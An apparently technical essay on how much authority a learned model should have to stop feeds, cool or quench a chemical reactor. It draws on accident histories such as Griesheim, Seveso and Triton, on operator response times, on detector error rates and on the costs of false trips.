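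Gustin reports that only 45% of the o-chloronitrobenzene had reacted and that the main reaction had an adiabatic temperature rise of about 100 K. The worst-case formula gives 80 + 0.55 × 100 = 135 °C, but the mixture reached at least 160 °C. He attributes the extra heat to decomposition reactions, which release almost three times as much heat per mole as the main reaction. Chemists found traces of these reactions in the yellow deposit that fell on the area. However, ARIA lists a starting temperature of 95 °C and a peak of 155 °C, and the main reaction could explain nearly all of that rise. The 45% is also uncertain because the sample came from an unmixed vessel, so the deposit is better evidence of decomposition than the temperatures are.

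About ten tonnes of the mixture escaped and contaminated about 300,000 square metres, including parts of two suburbs. AIChE's *What if Your Agitator Fails?* (2018) puts the direct costs at about 40 million Deutschmarks. It also states that nobody was injured, but *Accident in the Hoechst AG company 22 February 1993* (Heudorf, Neumann and Peters, 1994) records that 92 people with moderate symptoms were reported to the health authorities.

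An automatic system could repeat the technician's mistake. Jacket cooling works poorly in an unstirred vessel, so a designer might reasonably have the emergency sequence start the stirrer before it opens the coolant valve. At Griesheim, that sequence would have triggered the release. A learned controller rewarded for returning readings to their usual values could also learn to start the stirrer.

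A learned model might still have helped detect the problem. Steam heating, an open feed and a temperature of 80 °C are each unremarkable, but together they show that the reaction has barely started. A fixed rule can catch the same combination, though. For the resin process, Gustin recommends stopping the feed if the expected demand for cooling does not appear, and also whenever the stirrer is off. Griesheim had an alarm for a stirrer that failed, but Gustin believes it probably had none for a stirrer that nobody had started. An earlier accident with the same product at a plant in Japan hurt nine people when someone restarted a stopped stirrer.

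AIChE advises operators to get technical help before restarting a stirrer in a reactor. The person deciding needs to know how long the stirrer was off, what entered the vessel in the meantime, and how temperature and pressure changed. A thermometer in an unmixed vessel may not show the temperature of the contents accurately, whether a person or a model uses the reading.

Restarting a stirrer can be deadly even without a runaway reaction. At the Yenkin-Majestic paint factory in Columbus, Ohio, in April 2021, the stirrer of a resin kettle stopped while the operator was away. Unaware of this, he began cooling the batch and added solvent at about 20 °C to resin at about 220 °C, as AIChE (2023) describes. When the temperature did not fall, he looked through the sight glass, saw that the stirrer had stopped and turned it on. The solvent, which had been lying on top of the resin, vaporised as soon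 as the two mixed. CSB (2025), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, reports that vapour burst out through a failed manway and exploded, killing one worker and injuring eight others. CSB also faulted the company for having no engineering control to block the solvent while the stirrer was off.

### Hazards of a stopped plant

A shutdown can leave a mixture hot, unstirred and unattended. In July 1976, at Seveso in Italy, staff interrupted a batch of trichlorophenol on a Saturday morning and planned to finish it on Monday. They shut off the steam and, 15 minutes later, the stirrer. Seven and a half hours after that, a runaway reaction burst the safety disc and sprayed the contents, including about two kilograms of highly toxic dioxin, over the neighbourhood.

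Investigators disagree about what started the reaction. According to an account published by IChemE, it was heat that radiated into the mixture after the stop. Gustin argues that the mixture could have decomposed without extra heat if it stood long enough at its normal process temperature. On either account, closing the steam valve and stopping the stirrer did not make the batch safe. A model that stopped a batch at an arbitrary point would need data on whether the mixture could safely stand for hours at that point.

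Equipment can stay dangerous for weeks after a shutdown. CSB describes a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that had been shut down for five weeks when it exploded in October 2002. Steam had been leaking through closed valves and heating the 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene left inside, although staff believed they had isolated the column. According to HSE, powder left in a dryer may also start to decompose after a shutdown because the dryer's insulation holds heat.

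Rapid cooling also strains the vessel. When cold water enters the jacket of a hot reactor, the wall contracts unevenly. In a glass-lined reactor, which companies use for corrosive mixtures, this thermal shock can crack the lining. AIChE warns that material may also freeze onto the cold wall if the stirrer is off. The frozen layer acts as insulation, so a colder jacket may remove less heat. Solids can also settle out of the liquid, and sending the badly mixed contents onwards can upset the next unit.

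During a failed start-up at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in March 2001, staff diverted an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a catch tank. The plastic kept decomposing, foamed into the connecting pipes and hardened across the entrance to the vent line. Pressure built up behind the blockage, and when workers tried to open the tank about 12 hours later, its cover blew off, killing three of them. An emergency system that dumps a reactor's contents into another vessel can transfer the hazard in the same way, unless that vessel has enough cooling and a vent that stays clear.

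Connected units complicate the choice further. Ethylene plants compress hot gas from their furnaces and separate it at very low temperatures. *Ethylene Plant Case Studies* (Miller, 2025) compares the safety functions at three such plants. Two have trips to guard against gas flowing backwards when the main compressor stops, one at SIL 2 and one at SIL 3. The paper also lists a SIL 3 function for equipment that gets dangerously cold when the compressor stops, because cold can make steel brittle. Shutting down the compressor safely therefore depends on other protective equipment working. A model that reads only the compressor's measurements could recommend a shutdown without accounting for these hazards or the equipment that protects against them.

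Engineers can sometimes avoid such knock-on effects by making the trip less abrupt. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a high-temperature trip on a steam system at a UK refinery. Simulations showed that two temperature limits and a time delay would let normal control handle milder faults. The refinery could then avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which disrupt steam users downstream, without weakening the protection.

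### Restarts and the cost of a false trip

Every false trip leads to a restart, and start-ups have a bad safety record. Incidents are usually said to happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. CSB takes this figure from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored organisation. The guideline relied on a 1992 survey of large property losses. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020) still used the figure when plants reopened after pandemic closures.

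The "five times more often" figure is less informative than it sounds. CSB also credits the Center with the finding that most incidents happen during start-up. If the figure is a rate per hour of operation, both claims can be true only if start-ups take up more than a sixth of a plant's time, which is implausible for a unit that runs for months between stops. A 2010 study of refineries, also cited by CSB, found that half of all incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events combined.

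Of the 38 significant incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, three happened during the start-up of continuous processes and caused 22 deaths and more than 170 injuries (CSB, 2005). Others happened during batch start-ups. CSB chooses which accidents to investigate, so its cases are not a representative sample. The evidence supports treating start-up as unusually dangerous for its length, but it does not give the chance of an accident per restart, which a company would need to weigh extra false trips against fewer missed ones.

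Start-up is dangerous partly because flows, levels, temperatures and pressures all have to settle at once, often with automatic systems under manual control. A model trained mainly on steady operation would have little relevant data for this period. New control software can also make start-up harder. In August 2008, a runaway reaction killed two people at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, as staff restarted a unit after a control-system upgrade. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new system.

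IEC 61511 requires companies to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) says safety engineers often overlook this requirement because they concentrate on missed trips. It lists three reasons to take false trips seriously: they interrupt production, they create chances for human error during reset and restart, and they can make staff lose trust in the function and bypass it, which can cause missed trips.

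Few published figures exist for the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. The engineering consultancy Burns & McDonnell says in *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018) that one "can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars", but gives no data. The cost for a single batch reactor could be much lower, or higher if quenching ruins an expensive product or the shutdown cuts off feed to other units.

Miller reports a calculated rate of one false trip every 2.3 years for the 20 safety functions on one refrigeration compressor. A learned detector that caused one false trip a month would add nearly 28 over the same period. Each year, the added trips would cost $2.4 million, assuming $200,000 each, and operators would have to carry out 12 extra restarts.

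## How much time does a person have, and who should act?

Requiring the operator to confirm each trip before the model carries it out would reduce false trips. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) counts this as an advantage of human response, because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. But confirming takes minutes, and the invented reactor allows plenty of time in one state and almost none in another.

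### Adding up the minutes

The operator has to notice the warning, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. The process then needs time to respond, since fresh coolant has to fill the jacket and draw heat through the wall before the reactor temperature starts to fall.

Bridges, who heads the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, allows five minutes for diagnosis and decision together if the alarm is unambiguous and the process is simple. He allows ten if the operator has to find the cause in a complex unit. Both figures assume that the operator has a troubleshooting guide. Senior operators and an engineer estimate how long the action itself takes. A plausible budget for the invented reactor is:

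| Step (illustrative) | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 1 |
| Diagnose and decide | 10 |
| Stop the feed and open the reserve cooling | 2 |
| **Human response** | **13** |
| Wait for the process to respond | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** |

Bridges compares the human part with the maximum allowable response time, which runs from when the measurement reaches its alarm limit to when the operator's action can no longer prevent the accident. He wants this time to be at most half the process safety time, to leave a margin for the process to respond. He also wants it to exceed five minutes for work done entirely from the control room, and ten minutes if someone has to go out into the plant.

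A simple way to estimate the process safety time comes from Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*:

process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm setting) / rate of change

They then check the result with a simulation, because real processes rarely change at a constant rate. In their design for a para-xylene plant, one alarm sounded when the gas leaving a compressor reached 80 °C, and the compressor's limit was 120 °C. They simulated the fault behind this alarm and two other faults. In all three cases, the operator had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that the EEMUA alarm guideline recommends as a minimum for safety alarms, so none of the alarms could count as a protection layer.

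This formula measures time from the alarm, whereas the IEC 61511 definition measures it from the fault. PTQ divides the longer period into the time before the trip limit and the time left for the safety function to work. A company that compares an operator's 13 minutes with a published process safety time therefore has to check which event each is measured from.

### Time to maximum rate

A runaway is the worst case for a straight-line estimate because it accelerates. Chemists use the time to maximum rate under adiabatic conditions, meaning that no heat leaves the mixture. Dien, Fierz and colleagues (1994), in *The Thermal Risk of Autocatalytic Decompositions*, explain why this is realistic for a plant. In a reactor larger than about one cubic metre without active cooling, the heat lost through the walls is negligible beside the heat the reaction releases. The formula is

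t = c · R · T² / (q · E)

where t is the time in seconds, c the specific heat of the mixture in J/(kg·K), R the gas constant (8.314 J/(mol·K)) and T the absolute starting temperature in kelvin. The heat release at that temperature is q, in W/kg, and E is the activation energy in J/mol.

Suppose the invented mixture also decomposes when hot, releasing 10 W/kg at 100 °C with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol. The mixture's specific heat is 2,000 J/(kg·K). At 95 °C the decomposition releases 6.5 W/kg, which warms the mixture by 0.19 K per minute. Warming by RT²/E, here about 11 K, multiplies the reaction rate by roughly 2.7. The time to maximum rate is about 58 minutes, which is how long the mixture would take to warm by that amount at its initial warming rate.

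| Starting temperature (illustrative) | Heat release | Time to maximum rate | Half of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 °C, worst case in normal running | 6.5 W/kg | 58 min | 29 min |
| 120 °C, worst case after overcooling with the feed on | 52 W/kg | 8 min | 4 min |
| 140 °C, worst case after warming that batch back up | 227 W/kg | 2 min | 1 min |

If the operator is warned when the mixture reaches its worst-case temperature, a 13-minute response is easily fast enough at 95 °C but far too slow at 120 °C. Cutting the diagnosis from ten minutes to five would shorten the response to eight minutes, but at 120 °C that would still use all the available time and leave none for the coolant to work.

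Cooling is also less likely to work the later it starts. In the approximation behind the formula, the rate of heat release has doubled halfway through the time to maximum rate and quadrupled three-quarters of the way through. A jacket that could have controlled the mixture at the start may be too weak by the time someone opens the valve, which is a good reason to keep to Bridges' limit of one half.

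An operator has more time if alerted to the cooling failure itself, because the main reaction takes a while to heat the mixture to its worst-case temperature. In the overcooled batch at 60 °C, with the feed stopped and 40% of the charge unreacted, the mixture would take about 40 minutes to pass 100 °C. A low-flow alarm on the coolant would give the operator those 40 minutes, and it needs no learned model. If someone has already warmed the batch back to 80 °C, the mixture reaches 120 °C in under nine minutes. The operator then has at most about 17 minutes between the cooling failure and the peak of the decomposition, which is less than the 18 minutes the full response takes.

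Laboratories also use the formula in reverse to find the starting temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours. NETZSCH, which makes the measuring instruments, describes the risk of a runaway as low if the worst-case temperature of the main reaction stays below that temperature. For the invented mixture, the limit is about 60 °C, so the reactor would fail the test even in normal running. A real company might well change the process before discussing who should respond to its alarms.

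The formula assumes the reaction does not slow down as it uses up material. According to Dien and colleagues, this error is small for strongly exothermic reactions. Autocatalytic decompositions, which make their own catalyst, are harder to deal with because their temperature can stay flat for a long time and then shoot up, so a temperature alarm comes too late to be useful.

In one experiment, researchers heated dinitrophenol to 240 °C, cooled it and heated it again. The total time it spent hot before it decomposed was nearly the same as without the break, because the catalyst that had already formed survived the cooling. For a mixture like this, emergency cooling pauses the progress toward decomposition but does not reverse it. An operator who restarts the batch therefore has less time to act than the temperature suggests, and a model that uses only current measurements would overestimate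 that time.

### What an operator's response is worth

Other published guidance also uses HSE's figure of one failure in ten, but differs on how many minutes the operator needs. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, uses the figure if the operator has more than 20 minutes, clear indications, proper training and somebody always watching the process. If any of these is missing, it assumes the response always fails. The paper allows one failure in a hundred for responses that staff have drilled until they are automatic, which it says few plants achieve. It also mentions a company that does not count any alarm as protection if the process safety time is under ten minutes.

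Bridges accepts the same figure on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act. If the operator has less time, he asks for a calculation or site tests. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* doesn't specify a number of minutes. If a company claims that an alarm and its operator reduce risk by a factor of more than ten, HSE treats the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system, and the company has to meet IEC 61511 for both.

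The ten minutes for diagnosis come from the nuclear industry. Bridges bases them on figures published in 1983 by Alan Swain, a human-reliability specialist. In those figures, control-room staff have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and a 99% chance within 40. If the figures apply to a chemical plant, wrong diagnoses alone account for all of the one failure in ten that is allowed, before counting missed alarms or closing the wrong valve. Bridges would answer that operators normally need less than a minute to decide how to respond to the alarms companies rely on.

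These numbers are less certain than valve failure rates. The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the standard work from that period, gives estimated probabilities for analysts to adjust. A later method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, takes its probabilities from a panel of experts. It also assumes crews who have trained together in fixed roles, which may not describe a single operator on a night shift. HSE (2016) adds that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as reliable as the first estimate assumed.

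In Bridges' calculation, an operator who has only about two-thirds of the time a task normally takes is ten times as likely to fail. Bridges starts from a failure rate of 0.0008 for a task that someone performs several times a day, then multiplies it by factors for fatigue, communication, rare practice and other conditions. His worked example comes to 0.079, which he rounds up to 0.1. With the time shortage included, the unrounded figure would rise to 0.79, or about four failures in five attempts.

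Bridges also reports drills at three chemical sites, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Supervisors or engineers handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator responded correctly within the allowed time. Timing began once the operator had the card, so the drills did not test whether anyone would notice the alarm among others. He recommends doubling the error rates from drills to account for the stress of a real event.

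A learned detector makes such drills harder to design. Bridges does not count a response as a protection layer if the operator must diagnose a novel fault. Operators warned only that the reactor looks abnormal would have to do so. The company could cut the diagnosis time by telling them to stop the feed whatever the cause. They would then have to judge only whether the warning is true.

### Four degrees of authority

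The most widely used vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, so a plant could let a model detect trouble on its own and still have the operator control the valves. Four levels from their scale matter most for shutdown and cooling.

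| Authority | If the operator does not answer | Minutes needed (illustrative) | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise: the operator carries out the action | Nothing happens | 18 | Ample time and an action that needs knowledge the model lacks |
| Act on consent: the model acts after approval | Nothing happens | 16 | Ample time and an action that is costly or hard to undo |
| Act unless vetoed: the model acts when a stated time runs out | The action goes ahead | 16, if the operator is to judge the warning | Enough time to judge, and a missed action that is worse than a wrong one |
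| Act and report: the model acts at once | The action has already happened | 5 | Little time, or a cheap action that the operator can undo |

Having the system act once the operator consents saves only the two minutes the operator would have spent on the valves, because diagnosis takes most of the 13 minutes. Deciding whether to veto takes just as long as deciding whether to consent if the operator is to make a real judgement. But if the operator is busy with something else, a system that needs consent can leave a real emergency unanswered, while one that acts unless vetoed can shut the plant down on a false warning.

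A veto window is the stated time in which the operator can cancel an announced action. In the invented reactor, it would have to last 11 minutes to let the operator notice the warning, diagnose the problem and decide. A two-minute window could still help an operator who already knows what caused the warning, such as a technician testing a transmitter. Other operators would not have time to investigate, so the company should not treat their silence as agreement.

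When the AI acts first and then reports, the purpose of its message changes. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands give the International Society of Automation's definition of an alarm, which includes a condition that requires a timely response. A message that the feed has already stopped may not require a response, so the company could show it separately from the alarms.

The levels describe design choices and do not predict behaviour well. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex plants, agree with a critic that such models may not describe what operators do, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in practice.

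### Is a person in the loop always safer?

Consultants often recommend human oversight at every level of automation. Craig's slides, *Bots and Brains*, give chemical-plant examples of four levels and recommend operator checks at each, but set no limit on how long a check may take. At the highest level, the system runs the whole plant and a person steps in only for emergencies and failures. That person would have to take over when there is the least time to act, after going the longest without practice.

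The best argument for keeping a person in the loop is that operators know things the instruments do not measure. They may have heard that a pump is under repair or seen the same odd reading last week. A check by someone with different information can catch errors that three copies of a model would share. But that person needs enough time to make the check, and their judgement must not depend on whatever caused the problem. Bridges does not count a response as protection if it relies on the same operator whose mistake started the event, because the fatigue or misunderstanding that caused the mistake may persist.

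In the hypothetical batch at 120 °C, an operator asked for approval has about four minutes to act usefully but needs 11 to decide. Waiting for the operator's answer doubles the heat release, and that answer is little better than a guess. Conventional trips don't require operator approval for the same reason.

A small calculation shows when consent is worth having. Let p be the chance that a warning is right, h the chance that the operator fails to approve a right one in time, and s the chance that the operator stops a wrong one. A missed action costs M and a wrong action costs W. Compared with letting the model act at once, requiring consent reduces the expected cost if

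(1 − p) · s · W > p · h · M

If a model's warnings are right half the time, and an operator handles nine in ten correctly whether the warning is right or wrong, requiring consent is worthwhile only if a missed action causes less than nine times the loss of a wrong one. If nobody can answer in time, no action ever happens, so h and s are both 1 and requiring consent is the same as switching the function off.

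The cost of a missed action depends on the protection layers behind the model. Suppose that an explosion would cost $50 million and a wrongly quenched batch $200,000. Without other protection, a missed action would cost 250 times as much as a wrong one, and the model should act without asking. With a trip and a relief valve that each fail one time in a hundred, the expected cost of a missed action falls to $5,000 for the explosion plus the cost of an ordinary trip. It is then better for the model to ask for consent, as long as an ordinary trip costs well under $1.8 million. This result would be wrong if the layers shared a transmitter or could not deal with the fault. The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries, and a company should set a separate limit for these rather than weigh them against lost batches.

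The argument that the model must act because people are too slow is often weaker than it sounds. If the model doesn't act but an effective fixed-limit trip is ready, the plant usually still shuts down, but later. The argument is strong where the trip would act too late, as it might with an autocatalytic decomposition.

### Buying time with earlier warnings

A model that predicted the upset early enough would make the choice easier, because the operator could check the warning before any action was needed. The five to ten minutes of warning that Honeywell reports for its assistant would extend the eight minutes at 120 °C to between 13 and 18. In the best case, the operator would finish five minutes before the maximum rate, just as the coolant took effect, leaving no margin. Meeting Bridges' limit of one half would require a total of at least 26 minutes, so the warning would have to come about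 18 minutes before the eight-minute period began.

Earlier warnings are usually less certain, because many small disturbances that could grow into a runaway die out by themselves, and the model has to warn before it is clear which ones will grow. A company that sets the threshold earlier to give the operator more time also creates more false warnings, which take time away from the real one. It would do better to start with direct measurements of the cause, such as coolant flow and stirrer torque, which can come early and still be fairly certain.

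The company can also divide authority by action, so that an uncertain warning triggers only something mild. For the invented reactor, the rules might look like this:

1. The model may stop the feed at once and report it. The operator can resume the feed after checking the temperature and the accumulation.
2. The model may apply full jacket cooling only with the feed already stopped. It announces the cooling and allows a veto if the remaining time covers an 11-minute window and the five minutes the coolant needs. Otherwise it acts at once.
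3. Quenching ruins the batch, so the model needs consent while there is time for it. When there is not, a fixed-limit trip starts the quench. If no fixed limit can recognise the danger early enough, the company has to show that the model is reliable enough to act alone, or change the process.
4. The model may report a stopped stirrer but never restarts it, because of the danger seen at Griesheim.

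The first rule is not free of risk, since some processes become unstable or block their pipes when the feed stops.

The available time also changes during a batch. An operator might have time to approve an action during normal running but not an hour later, if the reactor has been overcooled and unreacted material has accumulated. A model could continuously recalculate the time and adjust its own authority to match, but the operator might then not know who was in charge, and an error in the estimated accumulation would give the model the wrong level of authority. It would be simpler to fix the authority for each phase of the batch in advance, using the shortest time that a credible fault in that phase could leave. Operators could then learn and practise the arrangement, although the model would sometimes act automatically when a person would have had time to check.

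## How often will the model be wrong, and how far can that be known in advance?

The authority a company gives a model in each phase of a batch should depend on how often the model is wrong. False trips are easier to measure than missed trips, because the company can connect the model to a running plant without letting it act and count how often it would have tripped. Missed trips show up only when something dangerous happens, which on a well-run unit may be once in ten years. Most published error rates come from simulators, and researchers who tested models on real equipment usually got much worse results.

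### How a learned trigger fails

The records that engineers use to train a model include few periods of trouble. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, divided the operating history of a sodium test loop into 2,796 segments. Steady running made up 96.4% of them and ordinary changes 3.4%, and none covered a start-up, a shutdown or a period of trouble.

A model's response to a plant state missing from its training data depends on how engineers trained it. A detector fitted only to normal running tends to flag anything unfamiliar, including a harmless start-up. A classifier trained on labelled faults has to assign a new fault to one of its existing categories, which may include "normal". Even a planned change of operating conditions can put the plant in a state the model wasn't trained on. Most researchers in this field test their methods on the Tennessee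 Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993 that can run in several operating modes. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) cautions that a detector trained in one of these modes may not work in another.

Plants also change after the training data is collected. In the invented reactor, suppose the jacket has to be at 50 °C to hold the mixture at 80 °C. If deposits on the wall cut heat transfer by 20%, the jacket has to be at 42.5 °C to remove the same heat. A model trained on the clean reactor could classify the colder jacket as a sign of extra heat from the reaction and trip a normal batch. Retraining it on data from the fouled reactor may stop the false trips, but the model then classifies a reduced cooling margin as normal. An ageing catalyst causes a similar problem, because the same temperatures and flows no longer give the same reaction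 rate.

A faulty sensor can mislead both the model and the normal control system. If the reactor's temperature transmitter reads 10 K low, the controller warms the jacket until the reading returns to 80 °C, which puts the mixture at 90 °C. A model that uses the same transmitter also gets 80 °C. The jacket would be about 10 K warmer than usual, which could point to the fault but could also mean that the reaction had slowed.

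Some sensor faults make the readings look healthier. One of Blakely's detectors scored how quickly each reading changed, so it ranked sensors stuck at a fixed value as less suspicious than working ones, which always have some noise. When Blakely replaced live readings with a recording of earlier ones, the detectors caught essentially none of the replayed data at a practical alarm rate. A data link that kept repeating old values would present the same problem.

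### Error rates on the simulator

Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compared five detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process. They fitted each method to fault-free data and then measured how often it classified the plant's state correctly. Their results for faults in the cooling system were:

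| Simulated fault | Worst of five methods | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature, sudden step | 85% | 99.7% |
| Reactor cooling water temperature, random variation | 48% | 72% |
| Reactor cooling water valve | 79% | 99.7% |
| Condenser cooling water temperature, sudden step | 16% | 99.7% |
| Condenser cooling water temperature, random variation | 83% | 98% |

The best method overall was a set of linear regressions, each predicting one measurement from all the others. Its accuracy was 65% to 70% for five of the 17 faults in the results, although the abstract gives a range of 80% to 100%. A separate model, trained on examples of each fault, classified the fault correctly about 99% of the time. That test covered only faults in the simulator, and a real plant can produce others.

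The results also leave out three of the simulator's 20 faults. According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), most studies exclude these three because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. That paper's detector, tested on all 20, had a mean ROC-AUC of about 0.77. ROC-AUC is the chance that a faulty sample gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1-score of 0.896, the highest of the methods it compared. An F1-score of 1 would mean that the detector caught every fault and raised no false alarms.

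A company can't calculate the number of false trips per year from any of these scores. Blakely's approach is more useful. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. Limiting the model to two false trips a year would require a rate of about two in a million, about 500 times stricter than 0.1%. Engineers could get closer to that by making the model wait until several readings in a row look abnormal, but ten readings would take five minutes.

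### Error rates on real equipment

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detection methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two distillation processes in pilot plants at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was consistently the best. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports "only very poor results" from preliminary tests on another real distillation plant.

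Few researchers can run such comparisons because companies usually keep their process data private. *NoBOOM*, published in 2025, offers what it calls the first collection of real chemical-process data for testing detectors. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

Blakely added the same seven artificial disturbances to data from the simulator and from the sodium loop. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best neural network on the simulator flagged all the readings affected by a drifting sensor and 90% of those affected by an unstable control loop. On the sodium loop, the figures were 10% and 1%. Older statistical methods declined much less, perfectly detecting six of the disturbances on the simulator and five on the sodium loop. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, not natural faults, and the two processes differ in other ways besides one being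 simulated. Still, the result is a good reason to try a simple statistical detector before a neural network.

A learned controller can also err by moving the valves in a way that breaks a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes staying within limits on average from staying within them at every step. Chemical plants typically need limits to hold at every step, both in training and in use, but standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee either kind of compliance.

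Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, tested a direct and a restricted form of learning on a simulated semi-batch polymerisation reactor. The reactor's limits applied to the adiabatic temperature as well as the current one, so a controller could break a limit by letting too much reactant accumulate. They trained 288 controllers to set the feed and cooling directly, with a high penalty for breaking a limit. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed for each, and only two of those broke limits in less than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two did so in 1.54%.

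The results were much better when Brandner and Lucia kept a conventional recipe and used training only to set its numbers, such as feed rates and temperature targets. The best of these controllers broke no limits in the 50 test batches and finished, on average, more than an hour faster than a manually tuned recipe. Operators could also read the resulting recipe, unlike a neural network that sets the valves directly.

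### Why most trips would be false

Suppose that a dangerous condition arises in the invented reactor once in ten years. The model detects 99% of such conditions and also causes two false trips a year. The share of its trips that are real is then

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 2) = 4.7%,

or about 1 in 21. Better detection would barely help, since a model that never missed would only raise the share to 4.8%. Reducing the false trips makes far more difference:

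| False trips (illustrative) | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 4.7% |
| One every two years | 17% |
| One every ten years | 50% |
| One every hundred years | 91% |

Operators may wait a long time for the first genuine trip. If dangerous conditions arise at random, there is a 61% chance that none occurs in the first five years, while the model causes about ten false trips.

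Good test results can hide how often a model's alarms will be false when abnormal cases are rare. *ChemSafeAI+* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a model that can send shutdown signals to a plant's controllers. In a test on synthetic data for ammonia production, it raised one false alarm in 492 normal cases and missed 31 of 1,008 abnormal ones. So 99.9% of its alarms were right, but two-thirds of the test cases were abnormal. If one case in 10,000 were abnormal, only about 1 alarm in 22 would be right at the same error rates. The synthetic data also counted some cases as abnormal because an impurity had crossed a set limit, and a fixed rule could catch those without a trained model.

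### Where to set the threshold

A model that is usually wrong may still be worth having, because an accident can cost hundreds of times as much as a trip. Let q be the probability of an accident if the model does nothing, C the cost of a trip and L the loss from an accident. Doing nothing costs qL on average. If a trip always prevents the accident, tripping costs C, so the model should trip when

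q > C / L.

Suppose the hypothetical reactor supplies other units, so a trip costs $0.5 million and an accident costs $200 million. The threshold for tripping is then a 0.25% chance of an accident. If the model trips at exactly this threshold, an accident would have occurred without the trip in only one of every 400 cases.

Tripping can also cause an accident, for instance during the restart. If the chance of this is r, tripping costs C + rL on average, and the threshold becomes C/L + r. With a 0.1% chance of the same $200 million accident, the threshold rises to 0.35%, or about 1 in 286. If the trip also prevents only nine in ten accidents, the threshold rises to about 0.39%.

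A model set this way is usually wrong when it acts, even though the setting is correct. In the ten-year example, about 21 trips would cost $10.5 million and prevent one accident that would have cost $200 million. An operator who saw only false trips could reasonably conclude the model was useless, and a manager who judged it by the share of correct trips would raise the threshold too far.

However, the 0.25% threshold is correct only if the model is the last defence. With the same backup as in the consent calculation (a fixed-limit trip and a relief valve that each fail one time in a hundred), a real upset that the model ignores costs about $515,000 on average: $495,000 for the fixed-limit trip and $20,000 for the rare accident. An early trip by the model costs $500,000 whether or not the upset is real, so the model should act only if it is about 97% certain. These figures leave out injuries,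 the cost of a release through the relief valve and any damage that earlier action would prevent. A company that uses the 0.25% threshold while relying on effective trips elsewhere will pay for many shutdowns that add little safety.

Both thresholds are only valid if the model's probabilities are accurate, which is very hard to check at the low one. Engineers would need well over a thousand situations that the model scored at 0.25%, and would have to see whether an accident followed each one without intervening. No company would do that on a real plant, so the figure would have to come from a simulator or from judgement.

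### What false trips do to trust

In laboratory experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it once its reliability fell below about 70%. An operator who responded to the invented model's alarms as often as they were true would respond to about one in 21.

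Experienced staff don't always react this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied collision alerts in American air traffic control, where nearly half the alerts were false, and found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts were ignoring them. But controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their screens, while an operator has no similarly easy way to check a reactor trip triggered by a combination of normal-looking readings.

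A trip works whether or not the operator trusts the model, so distrust mainly affects what happens afterwards. Staff may bypass the model or restart the plant without finding out why it stopped. Ye gives the risk of bypassing as one reason to take false trips seriously.

The second of these happened at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. In June 2017, a safety controller tripped part of the plant although everything seemed to be working normally. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and in a laboratory and found nothing very unusual, E&E News reports. Their investigation covered mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop. They attributed the trip to a malfunction, and the plant restarted.

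On 4 August the safety system tripped the plant again, and the engineers in the control room again saw nothing unusual. This time investigators found malware that had compromised six safety controllers. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes both shutdowns to a fault that the malware caused. An investigator quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* called the June inquiry "insufficient" and said it gave the attackers another two months in the network.

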